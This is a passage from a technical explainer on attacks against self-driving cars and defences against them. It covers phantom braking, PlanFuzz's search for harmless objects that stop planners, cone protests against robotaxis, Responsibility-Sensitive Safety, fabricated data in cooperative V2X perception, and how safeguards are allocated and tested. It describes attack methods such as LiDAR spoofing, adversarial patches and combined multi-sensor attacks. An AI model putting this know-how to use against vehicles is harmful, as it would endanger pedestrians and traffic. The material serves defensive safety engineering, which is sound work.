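An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to keep Λ below the figure in the last column. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 1 percent therefore reduces the evidence needed for a phantom object by a factor of 100 and makes hiding the pedestrian harder by the same factor.

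The choice of threshold may make little difference to an attacker if the software multiplies the evidence from each frame together. If each frame with a detection counts as evidence of 20 to 1, three frames are enough for the 1 percent threshold and four for the 50 percent threshold. But a projected picture fools the detector in every frame for the same reason, so the fourth frame adds almost no information. If the engineers allow for this by capping the evidence from any one sensor at 5,000 to 1, the probability reaches only about 5 percent. When only the LiDAR detects an object, a car with a 1 percent threshold then stops whether the object is a pedestrian or a fake, while a car with a 50 percent threshold stops in neither case.

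The formula also justifies a lot of braking for fakes. If a fake produces the same evidence as a real pedestrian, p is the share of such reports that are real. If failing to brake for a real pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for a fake, the car should keep braking until fakes outnumber real pedestrians by 99 to 1. Phantom braking under attack therefore doesn't prove that engineers set the threshold wrongly.

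### Harmless objects that stop a planner

Some of a planner's caution, such as leaving space beside a parked car, is also unrelated to uncertain detections. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where this caution makes a car stop or give up a manoeuvre because of objects that should not affect it. Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs.

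Stopping is often correct, so a fuzzer needs a rule for identifying when stopping is a mistake. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote "planning invariants", each of which states how a vehicle should behave in a given driving situation when the surrounding objects meet a given constraint. For example, a car following its lane should keep driving if every static object is outside the lane.

The search then works like this:

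1. PlanFuzz takes a moment from a simulated drive and adds objects at random, such as boxes, bicycles, vehicles or pedestrians.
2. It moves any object that breaks the constraint to a nearby position that satisfies it, for instance from inside the lane to just outside, and gives moving objects a lawful path.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop. If the planner stops when the free gap is narrower than the car, a smaller gap counts as closer.
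4. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process.

Step 3 needs the planner's source code. The manual work of marking the relevant decisions in it took less than an hour.

Wan and colleagues tested three planners, from versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo and from Autoware, in eight kinds of driving situation. They found nine flaws. The seven in Apollo affected both versions, and were still there in version 6.0:

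| Planner | Manoeuvre | Harmless object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car close behind | Never changes lanes |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle in the oncoming lane | Another vehicle or object in front of the stopped one | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle in the oncoming lane | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
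| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A person standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A person walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

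PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. Random sampling under the same constraints took 208 seconds, and a general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours.

The first flaw is the margin that the planners keep around static objects. Apollo 5.0 keeps 0.4 m clear, so if boxes stand just outside a 2.7 m lane on each side, the planner counts only 1.9 m as free. The car is 2.11 m wide, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin is 1.2 m, so the boxes can stand more than 80 cm outside the same lane and still block it. In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. They fed the LiDAR recording to Autoware's planner, which output a stop decision in every frame.

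At the stop sign, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, and counts any within 5 m of a lane's centre. Two parked bicycles are enough to make the car wait indefinitely, despite its time limits.

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the flaws to overcautious settings or logic and one to a probable programming error. The error needs only a patch, but shrinking safety margins to make the planner less cautious could make the car hit something. The researchers suggest margins that shrink only at low speed. On the 2.7 m lane, a planner that needs 0.4 m on each side at 50 km/h but 0.25 m at 10 km/h could slow down and pass. The attack would then slow the car instead of blocking the road. Slowing from 50 to 10 km/h at 0.15 g takes 63 m, so the car would have to recognise the narrow gap at least that far ahead to avoid braking harder.

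PlanFuzz gives the planner each object's true position and size, so none of these flaws depends on a perception error. A more robust network or a third sensor would only confirm that the boxes are there. An allocation therefore has to assign attacks of this kind to the planner, whose supplier can use a search like PlanFuzz to find the flaws. The search can't prove that no flaws remain, and Wan and colleagues could test only open-source planners.

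### People who stop robotaxis

Members of the public have exploited the caution of commercial robotaxis for years without any such tool. In San Francisco in 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes a Cruise car that switched on its flashing lights and sat still. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), the group did this dozens of times in a few months, and a car stayed frozen until someone removed the cone. Cruise replied that such obstruction risked causing congestion for local residents (Fortune, 2023).

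The method still works in 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has been pulling his car in front of Waymo's robotaxis, setting cones around them and throwing eggs. The district attorney's office was not pressing charges because it saw no damage. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 eggings since September.

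A person can also make a cautious car stop without any equipment. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026) describes people jumping in front of robotaxis to test them. Others have used the cars' caution to threaten passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and tried to lift it while shouting that he wanted to kill the three people inside, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). In May, two vandals attacked another Waymo for about ten minutes and shattered its windscreen. The passenger could not get customer service to move the car, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Barmann also describes Waymos blocking streets without being attacked, during a power cut in December 2025 and after the fireworks on 4 July 2026.

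Giving cones less weight would be a poor remedy. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports a passenger's account of a Waymo that drove through the cones into roadworks and then sped up. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars have also become more assertive in general. That may help them in a queue, but a person who refuses to move can still block any car that drives acceptably.

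None of these incidents necessarily violates either vehicle-level goal in the running example. A car that slows gently and then blocks the road for an hour has hit nobody and has not braked above 0.15 g. Engineers who want to cover this kind of attack need a third goal, such as:

*If the lane ahead is clear and at least 0.5 m wider than the car, the car shall not stand still for more than 10 s because of objects outside the lane.*

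This would rule out the box and bicycle attacks, but not those that use a cone on the bonnet or a person in front of the car. For those, the allocation has to rely on people, such as remote staff who can respond within a stated time.

### Safe-distance rules

Engineers can also try to set the right amount of caution by formula. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Weast recommends, which they developed at Mobileye. An RSS rule defines when a situation is dangerous and the "proper response" that the car must then make. For a car following another, the situation is dangerous if the gap is smaller than the minimum distance in the motorway calculation by Yu and colleagues. That calculation used the same braking rate for both cars, but the original formula has two: b_r,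 the least that the rear car will brake, and b_f, the most that the front car might. The proper response is to brake at b_r or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. It can be proved by induction that a car that starts with a safe gap and always responds properly returns to a safe gap or stops before it can hit the car ahead.

The guarantee holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_f, so a higher b_f makes the car behind more cautious. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time, b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 13.6 m. If the front car could stop instantly (an infinite b_f), the safe gap is 25.7 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle such values, because assuming instant stops would prevent a normal flow of traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019)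 adds that using one worst-case distance for both icy hills and dry, flat roads would probably produce a car that nobody wants to use. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own limits.

For pedestrians, RSS also depends on who has priority. If a person stands on a residential street, the car must be able to stay more than 50 cm away from her, which is how far she would move if she accelerated at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s and then braked at the same rate. If the car has a green light, RSS allows the assumption that a person waiting at the crossing will stay on the pavement. On the residential street, if the car wrongly measures a standing person as moving towards it at 1 m/s, the same formula extends the 50 cm to 1.75 m. An attacker who can make her appear to walk slowly towards the car can therefore make RSS require braking when she is standing still.

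The proof takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the method, says the method's rules cover only a stated range of situations. In its example, a comet strike is outside that range, and the car is not responsible for the resulting collision. A phantom object is also outside the proof, but the car still brakes for it.

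Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, using three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p of missing a danger and at most p of reporting a false one, and two systems err together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. The vote then errs with probability at most 6cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, that is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They argue that c is low because weather and metal objects affect different sensors differently, but this is not evidence about attacks. If one attack always makes two systems fail together, c is 1/p and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times as high.

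Weast notes that RSS can add distance to its calculations in case the sensors are slightly off. The extra distance protects pedestrians from small position errors, but it also lets a phantom object trigger the brakes from farther away.

RSS suits the pedestrian goal better than the phantom-braking goal. Under RSS, the following driver is responsible for keeping a safe gap, so a car can brake firmly for a phantom object and cause a rear-end collision while following every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that braking hard for a "ghost" can be dangerous with a car behind, but they rely on the sensor vote to make such braking rare.

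### Softer responses

Graded braking, in which the car brakes gently on weak evidence and hard on strong evidence, gives the car more time to check whether an object is real. If the car in the running example starts braking at 0.15 g when the pedestrian comes into view at 60 m, it can wait about 5.5 s before it has to brake hard, instead of 2.7 s. The sensors record 55 frames in that time.

Cautious braking gives an attacker an easy way to slow traffic. Needless gentle braking does little harm, so the threshold formula recommends it on very weak evidence. If it does a hundredth as much harm as needless hard braking and works as well when it starts early, Λ need only be about 10. A phantom object that lasts 5.5 s then slows the car by 29 km/h without the braking exceeding 0.15 g. A driver who follows one second behind and copies the braking after 1.5 s uses up 12 m of a 13.9 m gap. Engineers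 should therefore also limit the total speed lost to gentle braking, at least until the evidence improves.

A car can also slow down before there is any object to brake for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that in heavy fog, the affected sensors will make the car drive slowly, so that even an emergency stop for a phantom object is not dangerous. Driving slowly clearly helps pedestrians, because the car needs less room to stop, but the benefit to the traffic behind depends on the gap. At 30 km/h, a follower that stays 13.9 m back and reacts in 1.5 s can stop without hitting the car in front if both brake at 6 m/s². With only a one-second gap, it would still hit the car in front at about 25 km/h. An attacker could also slow every passing car with a lamp that degrades one sensor, without having to fake an object.

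Another option is to check a second sensor before braking hard. As with the voting rules for two channels, this protects against a fake object in one sensor but not against an attack that hides the pedestrian from one. If the car brakes anyway when the second sensor gives no clear answer, an attacker can create the phantom object in one sensor and merely blind the other, which is usually easier than fooling both. If the car doesn't brake in that case, blinding the second sensor is enough to stop it from braking for a real pedestrian. The check also takes time, and a delay of 0.5 s means that the first sensor has to detect the pedestrian 30 m away instead of 23 m.

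The last possibility is to make the limit depend on the traffic behind. Needless braking is likely to do little harm on an empty road but much more in front of a heavy lorry, and an attacker can wait for the lorry. If that harm, C_p, is 20 times as great at that moment, the threshold should rise from 1 to 17 percent, and the attacker needs evidence 20 times as strong. But an attacker who wants the car to hit someone can now make that more likely by tailgating it or faking a vehicle behind it. If the planner kept to the 15 km/h limit for a real pedestrian because of the lorry, the car would hit her at 35 km/h.

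The traffic behind should therefore affect only how the car responds to unconfirmed objects. Even then, the pedestrian safety goal depends partly on the rear sensors, so engineers have to include them in its fault tree. The design also loses some of the simplicity of RSS, which treats each pair of road users separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that if the front car must also react to a car approaching from behind, it may have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

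## Using other vehicles' observations as a cross-check

Another car on the same street may already have a view that could show whether a planner is about to brake for a pedestrian or for a phantom object. In cooperative perception, vehicles share sensor data or detections over vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio, which connects them to each other and to roadside equipment.

Suppose the pedestrian in the running example wears an adversarial patch on the front of her jacket. An oncoming car's camera sees her from behind, so the patch is out of view, and a laser aimed at the first car's LiDAR will usually miss the oncoming car's. The oncoming car may also see people whom a parked van hides from the first car. The two viewpoints are not fully independent, because clothing with an adversarial pattern on all sides may fool both cameras, particularly if both cars run the same network.

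### What vehicles share and what a signature proves

Cars can share raw sensor data, learned features or finished detections. Raw sensor data, such as LiDAR points, carries the most information but needs the most bandwidth. Learned features are grids of numbers from the middle layers of a network, which the receiving car merges with its own before running the remaining layers. Finished detections are short lists of boxes. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names SAE J3224 and the Collective Perception Message from ETSI, a European standards body, as standards for sharing detections.

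V2X security standards protect a message's integrity and control who may send one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that an attacker who controls a car can alter the data before the protocol protects it, so the false message still carries a valid signature. An uncompromised car can also sign a false report if someone is spoofing its LiDAR. Secure hardware could help show that nobody has altered the software, but it would not detect false laser echoes.

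### Attacks from 2021 to 2026

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked the grids of numerical features that cars share with each other. The malicious car used gradients to find the small changes to each number in its grid that caused the most detection errors. With one attacker among two cars, the victim's average precision fell from 82 to 8 on a scale of 100. With one among four it fell from 90 to 52, and with one among six from 93 to 76, because honest cars diluted the false data. When three of four cars were malicious, average precision fell to 12 if the attackers cooperated and to 24 if they did not.

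Tu and colleagues also tested two defenses. Replacing an average in the fusion network with a median raised precision under attack from 52 to 68 with four cars, but lowered it from 90 to 87 without an attack. Adversarial training restored almost all the lost precision against a single attacker, but the precision of a network trained against one attacker was only 75 against three.

This attack is easy to notice because it creates errors everywhere. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced it, each frame contained 56 false boxes on average, but the attack worked at a chosen location only 14 to 22 percent of the time. They therefore designed attacks that add or remove one object at a chosen place. To fake a car in raw LiDAR data, the attacker calculates where its own laser beams would have hit the car and moves the recorded points there. To erase a real object, the attacker covers it with points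 from a shape that the detector tends to overlook. For shared features, the attacker starts from similar false points and improves the result with one gradient step per LiDAR sweep. The attacker prepares each message from the previous sweep so that it arrives on time.

They tested 300 simulated scenarios for each attack, with three to five connected cars:

| Data shared | False object appears | Real object vanishes |
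|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Learned features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When cars share finished detections, an attacker can easily add a false box, but a real object stays on the list as long as one honest car reports it. When they share learned features instead, taking part can make a car miss an object that its own sensors recorded. Pedestrians were easier to erase than vehicles because they reflect fewer laser points. In replays of recordings from three real cars, Apollo stopped for a false vehicle in one scenario and detected an erased vehicle too late to avoid a collision in another.

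The newest of these attacks shifts the apparent position of real objects instead of adding or deleting them. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attacker who simulates how a nearby vehicle would look to LiDAR if it were slightly to one side, then converts the result into features. Honest cars' data about the true position often outweighs these features if they are sent unchanged, so the attacker multiplies them, typically by two or three, and uses a small network to correct them to suit the scene. Preparing a message takes about 36 milliseconds.

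The attack succeeded 75 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the fusion network, in single frames of simulated data with intended shifts of 0.5 to 2 m. An attack counted as successful if the detected box's overlap with the attacker's intended box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. In attacks over several frames, Zhang, Zhang and Mao kept each false position within 0.5 m of the true one. The victim's tracker and predictor can turn this small drift into a predicted lane change.

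They also ran closed-loop tests with two connected cars, the victim and the attacker. The victim braked without cause on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost 11.7 km/h on average within a second. That deceleration is about twice the 0.15 g threshold in the phantom-braking goal, but the average loss is within the 15 km/h limit. In the worst run, the car slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h, a loss that exceeds the limit. A car at 50 km/h has more speed to lose, so these tests may understate the danger. In 4 of 10 other runs, the attacker delayed the victim's braking by making a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane. Existing defences detected at most about 13 percent of the multi-frame attacks on recorded traffic.

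### Comparing maps of occupied space

Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed a defence that checks shared perception against simple geometry:

1. Each car divides the ground around it into occupied, free and unknown areas. An area is free if the laser beams reach the ground there with nothing in the way.
2. The cars exchange these maps, and each receiver moves the occupied areas to allow for the time since the sender's measurement.
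3. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It keeps its own map where another car contradicts it, and treats conflicts between other cars as unknown.
4. It compares the merged map with the detected objects. A box in free space may be a phantom object, and an occupied area without a box may be a missed detection.

In the detailed results, this check caught 81 to 84 percent of the paper's own attacks, although the abstract gives 91.5 percent. It works only if at least one honest car can see the place under attack. The maps also stop 50 m from each car, so if no other car is closer to the pedestrian, the car in the running example has 19 frames left for this check instead of 26.

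The check is weaker for pedestrians. It flagged 78 percent of false pedestrians but only 38 percent of missing ones, with false-alarm rates of about 14 percent. These figures count ordinary detector errors as well as attacks. Small shifts are also hard to catch because the false box still covers most of the occupied area. In the tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the check raised an alarm only when the conflicting area reached about 2.7 m². A pedestrian covers perhaps a tenth of that area, so one could disappear from the detections without triggering an alarm.

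### Sampling partners until they agree

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, a method for finding a group of partner vehicles without an attacker. The car first detects objects using only its own data. It then picks a few partners at random, adds their features and runs the detector again. If the two results are similar enough, the car uses the combined result. Otherwise it picks another group, and if it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own sensors.

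If a share η of the partners are attackers, a group of s partners is honest with probability of about (1 − η)^s. To find an honest group with probability p, the car needs up to

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)

attempts. With one attacker in five, groups of three and p = 0.99, that is seven attempts. With two attackers in five, it is 19. In tests with one attacker among five partners, seven attempts gave an average precision of 77, compared with 40 without a defence and 64 for the car's own sensors alone. But each attempt took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. At ten frames a second, the car has time for only three, and with three attempts the method found a suitable group in 77 percent of frames.

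Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that changes the output only slightly could pass the comparison. A result that differs by one pedestrian in a busy street may still count as similar.

The Pretend Benign attack exploits a related weakness by changing the shared data in places the victim sees poorly and leaving it mostly intact where the victim can check it. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which needs no access to the victim's network and got past ROBOSAC nearly every time. The paper also describes a check that combines positions, movement over time and each sender's history, which caught more than 90 percent of such attacks.

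Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that attacks on blind spots seldom cause dangerous driving because the affected objects are usually far away. In their example, the nearest error was more than 20 m from the victim. But the car in the running example needs 23 m to stop at 50 km/h, so that distance leaves little safety margin.

### Trust scores and checks on single objects

A trust score combines a sender's past reports into one number. In a common Bayesian version, α counts the evidence that the sender is reliable, β counts the evidence against it, and the score is α/(α + β). If both start at 1 and a malicious car reports 19 real objects and one phantom pedestrian in each of 26 frames, the true reports keep its score at 495/522, or about 0.95, despite a false report in every frame.

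Liu and colleagues' system, SABER, addresses this by scoring some objects separately. It checks each sender's reports about each object for repeated contradictions. After enough contradictions, it creates a separate score for that sender and object, based on the other cars' reports. The lowest of these scores limits trust in the sender. In the simplified example, a separate score for the phantom pedestrian would fall to 1/28, or about 0.04. SABER assumes that there is only one attacker and that the attacker doesn't falsely declare an object to be outside its field of view.

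PoseGuard, the defence that Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose against their own attack, also checks objects individually. It first selects objects close enough to the car's planned path to affect its driving. For each one, it compares the position from the shared data with the position from the car's own sensors. If these disagree, it extracts the features around that object from every car's grid and measures how much they differ. A check on the whole grid would miss the attack, which changes less than 0.3 percent of it.

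At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, PoseGuard detected 58 to 84 percent of the multi-frame attacks in simulated data and about half in real recordings. However, it mainly detects features that the attacker has multiplied. When the attacker sent features without multiplying or correcting them, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 percent of single-frame attacks on simulated data, and 42 to 68 percent of the attacks still moved the object as intended. An adaptive attacker could therefore accept a lower success rate to make detection much less likely.

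Several attackers create a further problem for trust scores based on how closely the senders' features match, because similar false features support each other. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, combine three measures to reduce this effect:

- how far a sender's whole grid is from the other cars' grids
- how far it is from a consensus in areas where the receiver's detector is active but uncertain
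- how closely its pattern in those areas matches the receiver's own features

The receiver then gives less weight to senders with low combined scores. Under Pretend Benign attacks, average precision on a scale from 0 to 1 was:

| Attackers | No defence | LUCIA, an older trust-score defence | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

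GLST clearly handles several attackers better, but the attackers in these tests worked independently, so the results don't cover collusion. GLST also relies heavily on the receiver's own data, and uses it as the consensus when three or fewer cars take part. If a laser has erased a pedestrian from that data, GLST may lower its trust in honest senders that still detect her.

### How many honest cars a street needs

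Voting between cars assumes that most of the cars that can see the place in question are honest, and cars that are within radio range but cannot see it do not count. Under the 2f + 1 rule for voting channels, the receiving car and one honest neighbour can outvote one liar. If an attack also hides a pedestrian from the receiving car's own sensors, two of the voters are wrong, and the vote needs five cars: the receiver, the liar and three honest neighbours.

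When a street has only two connected cars, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between them, so the car receiving a report must choose between its own observations and the other car's. Relying on its own protects it from false reports, but it then also ignores a correct report of a pedestrian whom an adversarial patch has hidden from its perception network.

Suppose ten other cars can see the pedestrian, and each independently has a one in ten chance of being connected. The chance that at least three are connected is only 7 percent. If half of all cars are connected, it is 95 percent. An attacker may still defeat the vote by using several stolen signing keys to pose as several cars. Zhang, Jin and colleagues add that an attacker can send false data to the victim alone, so the other cars never receive it and cannot flag it.

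Cooperative perception has standards and industry backing, but engineers cannot assume that neighbouring cars will have it. The mobile-communications body 3GPP standardised cellular V2X radio in 2017, and by 2023 there had been road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. In 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao wrote that investment by companies such as Huawei, Bosch and Qualcomm was driving deployment, but their tests used open-source research systems. For now, a manufacturer should ensure that its cars can meet both vehicle-level goals without receiving any messages.

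### Three rules for using V2X data

The effect of a false message depends on what the receiving car allows messages to change:

| What messages may do | Pedestrian goal | Phantom-braking goal |
|---|---|---|
| Only add caution | An honest message can help, and a false one cannot hide her | A false message can cause braking |
| Only veto phantom objects | A false message can hide her | An honest message can help, and a false one cannot add an object |
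| Both | Honest messages can help, but false ones can hide her | Honest messages can help, but false ones can cause braking |

Adding caution is the safest rule for the pedestrian. The 0.3 percent removal rate for finished detections supports this rule, but only if the software keeps the car's own detections separate. Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that a false, shifted box can replace the correct one when software removes duplicates. The car should therefore keep its own box even when a message contains a similar box with a higher confidence score.

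Designers must still decide how hard the car should brake for a pedestrian whom only one other car reports. Suppose a true message arrives when she is 60 m away, and the car's own sensors never detect her. After a delay of 0.5 s, braking at 0.15 g slows the car to about 22 km/h before it hits her. Stopping in time would take about 0.19 g, but braking that hard for a false message could violate the phantom-braking goal. A reasonable compromise is to brake gently on one sender's report and harder only if a second sender or the car's own sensors confirm it.

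Letting other cars veto a detection is useful when someone spoofs the car's LiDAR and several other cars can see that the road is clear. But if one message is enough for a veto, a single malicious car can make the receiver ignore a real pedestrian. The allocation should therefore not allow a veto when only two cars are connected.

Letting other vehicles' observations both add and remove detected objects makes sense only with enough honest observers. Sharing learned features automatically allows both, because another car's features can raise or lower the score of any object. A manufacturer that wants to share features should therefore run a separate detector on the car's own sensors and prevent the shared result from overruling it.

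For a car that shares finished detections, engineers could write:

*No radio message shall delete, move or delay an object that the car's own sensors report. If only one other vehicle reports an object, the car shall brake for it at no more than 0.15 g and lose no more than 15 km/h.*

Testers can check this with one malicious car and no honest neighbours. The car should send a phantom pedestrian, a copy of a real pedestrian that has been shifted and given a higher confidence score, a false report of free space, and a position that drifts by up to 0.5 m. Testers should then repeat the tests while a patch or laser attacks the receiving car's own sensors, because an attacker may do both at once.

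## Writing the allocation down and testing it against joint attacks

An attacker can send a car a radio message reporting an object that isn't there, while using a laser to add the same object to the car's LiDAR data. Different teams probably built the two safeguards under attack, and each safeguard may have passed its own tests. To find combined attacks like this, engineers need one document that lists all the requirements, the attacks each safeguard should resist, and anything it shares with the others.

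### A finished allocation for the example car

Suppose the car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, each with its own detector and tracker. The car brakes hard for an object in its path if at least two of these channels report it, and at no more than 0.15 g if only one does.

| Safeguard | Requirement for each goal | Attacks it should resist | What it shares with other rows | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
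| Camera network | Pedestrian: detects her in 3 of any 5 frames between 60 m and 23 m. Phantom braking: reports a false pedestrian in at most 2 of any 5 frames | Patterns of up to 0.2 m² on clothing; printed or projected pictures | Clock and calibration; strong light also reaches the LiDAR | No failure in 299 approaches with the worst pattern, or in 299 with the worst picture |
| LiDAR channel | The same limits, without camera or radar data | Patterns and pictures that leave an object's shape unchanged; radar spoofing | Clock and calibration; strong light also reaches the camera | Approaches with the camera and radar disconnected |
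| Radar channel | The same limits, without camera or LiDAR data | Patterns, pictures, lasers and strong light | Clock and calibration | Approaches with the camera and LiDAR disconnected, some with a person beside a parked car |
| Trackers | Pedestrian: confirm her after 3 detections in 5 frames and keep her through gaps of up to 6. Phantom braking: cause no more than 0.6 s of braking after detections stop | Short gaps and brief false detections | All three channels run the same tracking program | Gaps, jumps and slow drifts added to recorded approaches |
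| Vote | Pedestrian: confirms her if two channels report her. Phantom braking: confirms nothing that only one channel reports | Any attack on one channel | Relies on all three channels | 12 falsified versions of each recorded approach |
| Planner | Pedestrian: brakes at 6 m/s² for a confirmed object in the path, and at 0.15 g if one channel reports it. Phantom braking: never exceeds 0.15 g for one channel's report | False reports from one channel; harmless objects beside the lane | Map and satellite position | A search for harmless objects that stop the car |
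| Radio rule | Pedestrian: no message deletes, moves or delays an object that the car's sensors report. Phantom braking: one sender can cause at most 0.15 g and a loss of 15 km/h | False messages from one sender | Satellite position | One malicious sender, with and without an attack on the sensors |

The camera requirement will probably be the hardest to meet. If a pedestrian's patterned jacket fools the camera, the LiDAR and radar can outvote it. But if someone also erases the pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera and radar must both detect her despite the jacket.

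The requirements must also fit the time available. If two channels confirm the pedestrian by 53 m, the car has 30 m, or 2.2 s, before it must start its stopping sequence. A plausibility check that needs ten frames would use almost half that time. The example car has no such check, because the vote already rejects a phantom object that appears in only one channel, and a check could discard the detection of a real person.

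Full-body patterned clothing combined with a laser can defeat the vote. If only the radar still detects the pedestrian, the car brakes at 0.15 g and hits her at about 27 km/h. If the manufacturer lowered the car's top speed by 8 km/h, to 42 km/h, the same braking would stop it about 2 m short of her, protecting her against attacks on any two channels. However, a phantom object in one channel could then bring the car gently to a stop, which violates neither goal but blocks the road.

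The full requirement for the pedestrian goal could read:

*In daylight, on a dry, level road, the car shall not touch a pedestrian in its path who has been in plain view from at least 60 m. This applies at up to 50 km/h if attacks on the agreed list mislead one of the camera, LiDAR and radar channels, and at up to 42 km/h if they hide her from two. For the worst attack that testers find in each case, at most 1 percent of approaches may end in contact.*

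For phantom braking, it could read:

*On the same roads and at up to 50 km/h, with nothing in the car's path or about to enter it, no episode of automatic braking above 0.15 g shall take more than 15 km/h off the car's speed. This applies if attacks on the list falsify any one channel, if a printed or projected picture accompanies false LiDAR or radar data, and if one other vehicle sends false messages. For the worst attack that testers find in each case, at most 1 percent of drives may exceed the limit.*

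The safeguards do not cover some attacks. One object might deceive all three sensors, an attacker might create the same phantom object in the LiDAR and radar data, and at 50 km/h a strong lamp might blind the camera and LiDAR together. The allocation should list these attacks so that whoever approves the car can accept the risk or ask for another safeguard.

### Tracing an attack from the sensor to the road

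Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers, from a search covering 2015 to 2025, and developed a diagram for tracing such attacks, the System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are physical attacks (such as LiDAR spoofing), errors inside the system (such as a false detection) and effects on the road (such as hard braking). Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. An arrow can start from several nodes, for example when the system fails to detect a pedestrian only if the camera and the LiDAR both miss her.

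Each node has grades for how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuously it lasts and how large it is. It also records whether the target is moving, whether the error changes over time, and how close to the car it takes effect. The main rules are:

- An error keeps its grades as it spreads, unless another rule changes them.
- An attack that works in fewer than 90 percent of frames gets at most medium continuity.
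- A tracker can raise continuity from medium to high, because it keeps objects through gaps.
- Misleading a tracker takes at least medium continuity and misleading a predictor takes high continuity. In both cases the error must change over time.
- Prediction can turn an error at medium distance into an apparent threat close to the car.
- An error in one sensor gets through fusion only if it dominates the fused result.
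- An error leads to braking or a collision only if it takes effect close to the car.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues illustrate the graph with an attacker who uses LiDAR spoofing to fake a vehicle ahead. On the shorter of two paths, the LiDAR detector reports the ghost vehicle close to the car, the false detection gets through fusion, and the planner brakes hard. They consider this path impractical in many cases, because spoofing an object within 5 m of a modern LiDAR is difficult. On the longer path, the ghost vehicle moves at a medium distance. The tracker follows it, the predictor forecasts that it will cross the car's path, and the planner brakes for the predicted collision. The attacker has to sustain the false data over many frames, which the researchers say existing techniques can do.

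Spoofing is difficult within 5 m, but this gives the example car little protection because at 50 km/h it must react to anything in its path from at least 23 m away. Engineers should therefore define "close" by the car's stopping distance. If only the LiDAR is attacked, the vote blocks both paths, since the ghost vehicle then causes braking of no more than 0.15 g. The attacker can get past the vote by adding a picture for the camera or a fake radar echo, so testers need to try LiDAR spoofing with each.

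The continuity grades are also too coarse for this car. Hiding the pedestrian in 15 well-chosen frames out of 26 prevents confirmation, but the attack's continuity grade in the graph is medium at best because it covers only 58 percent of the frames.

The graph is useful for finding combinations that researchers have rarely tested. The following list adapts several of them to the example car and adds a radio attack, which the original graph does not cover:

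| Attack | How it could affect the car | Goal at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned clothing and a laser that erases LiDAR points | Two channels miss the pedestrian, so the vote does not confirm her | Pedestrian |
| A projected person and matching false LiDAR points | Two channels report the phantom object, so the vote confirms it | Phantom braking |
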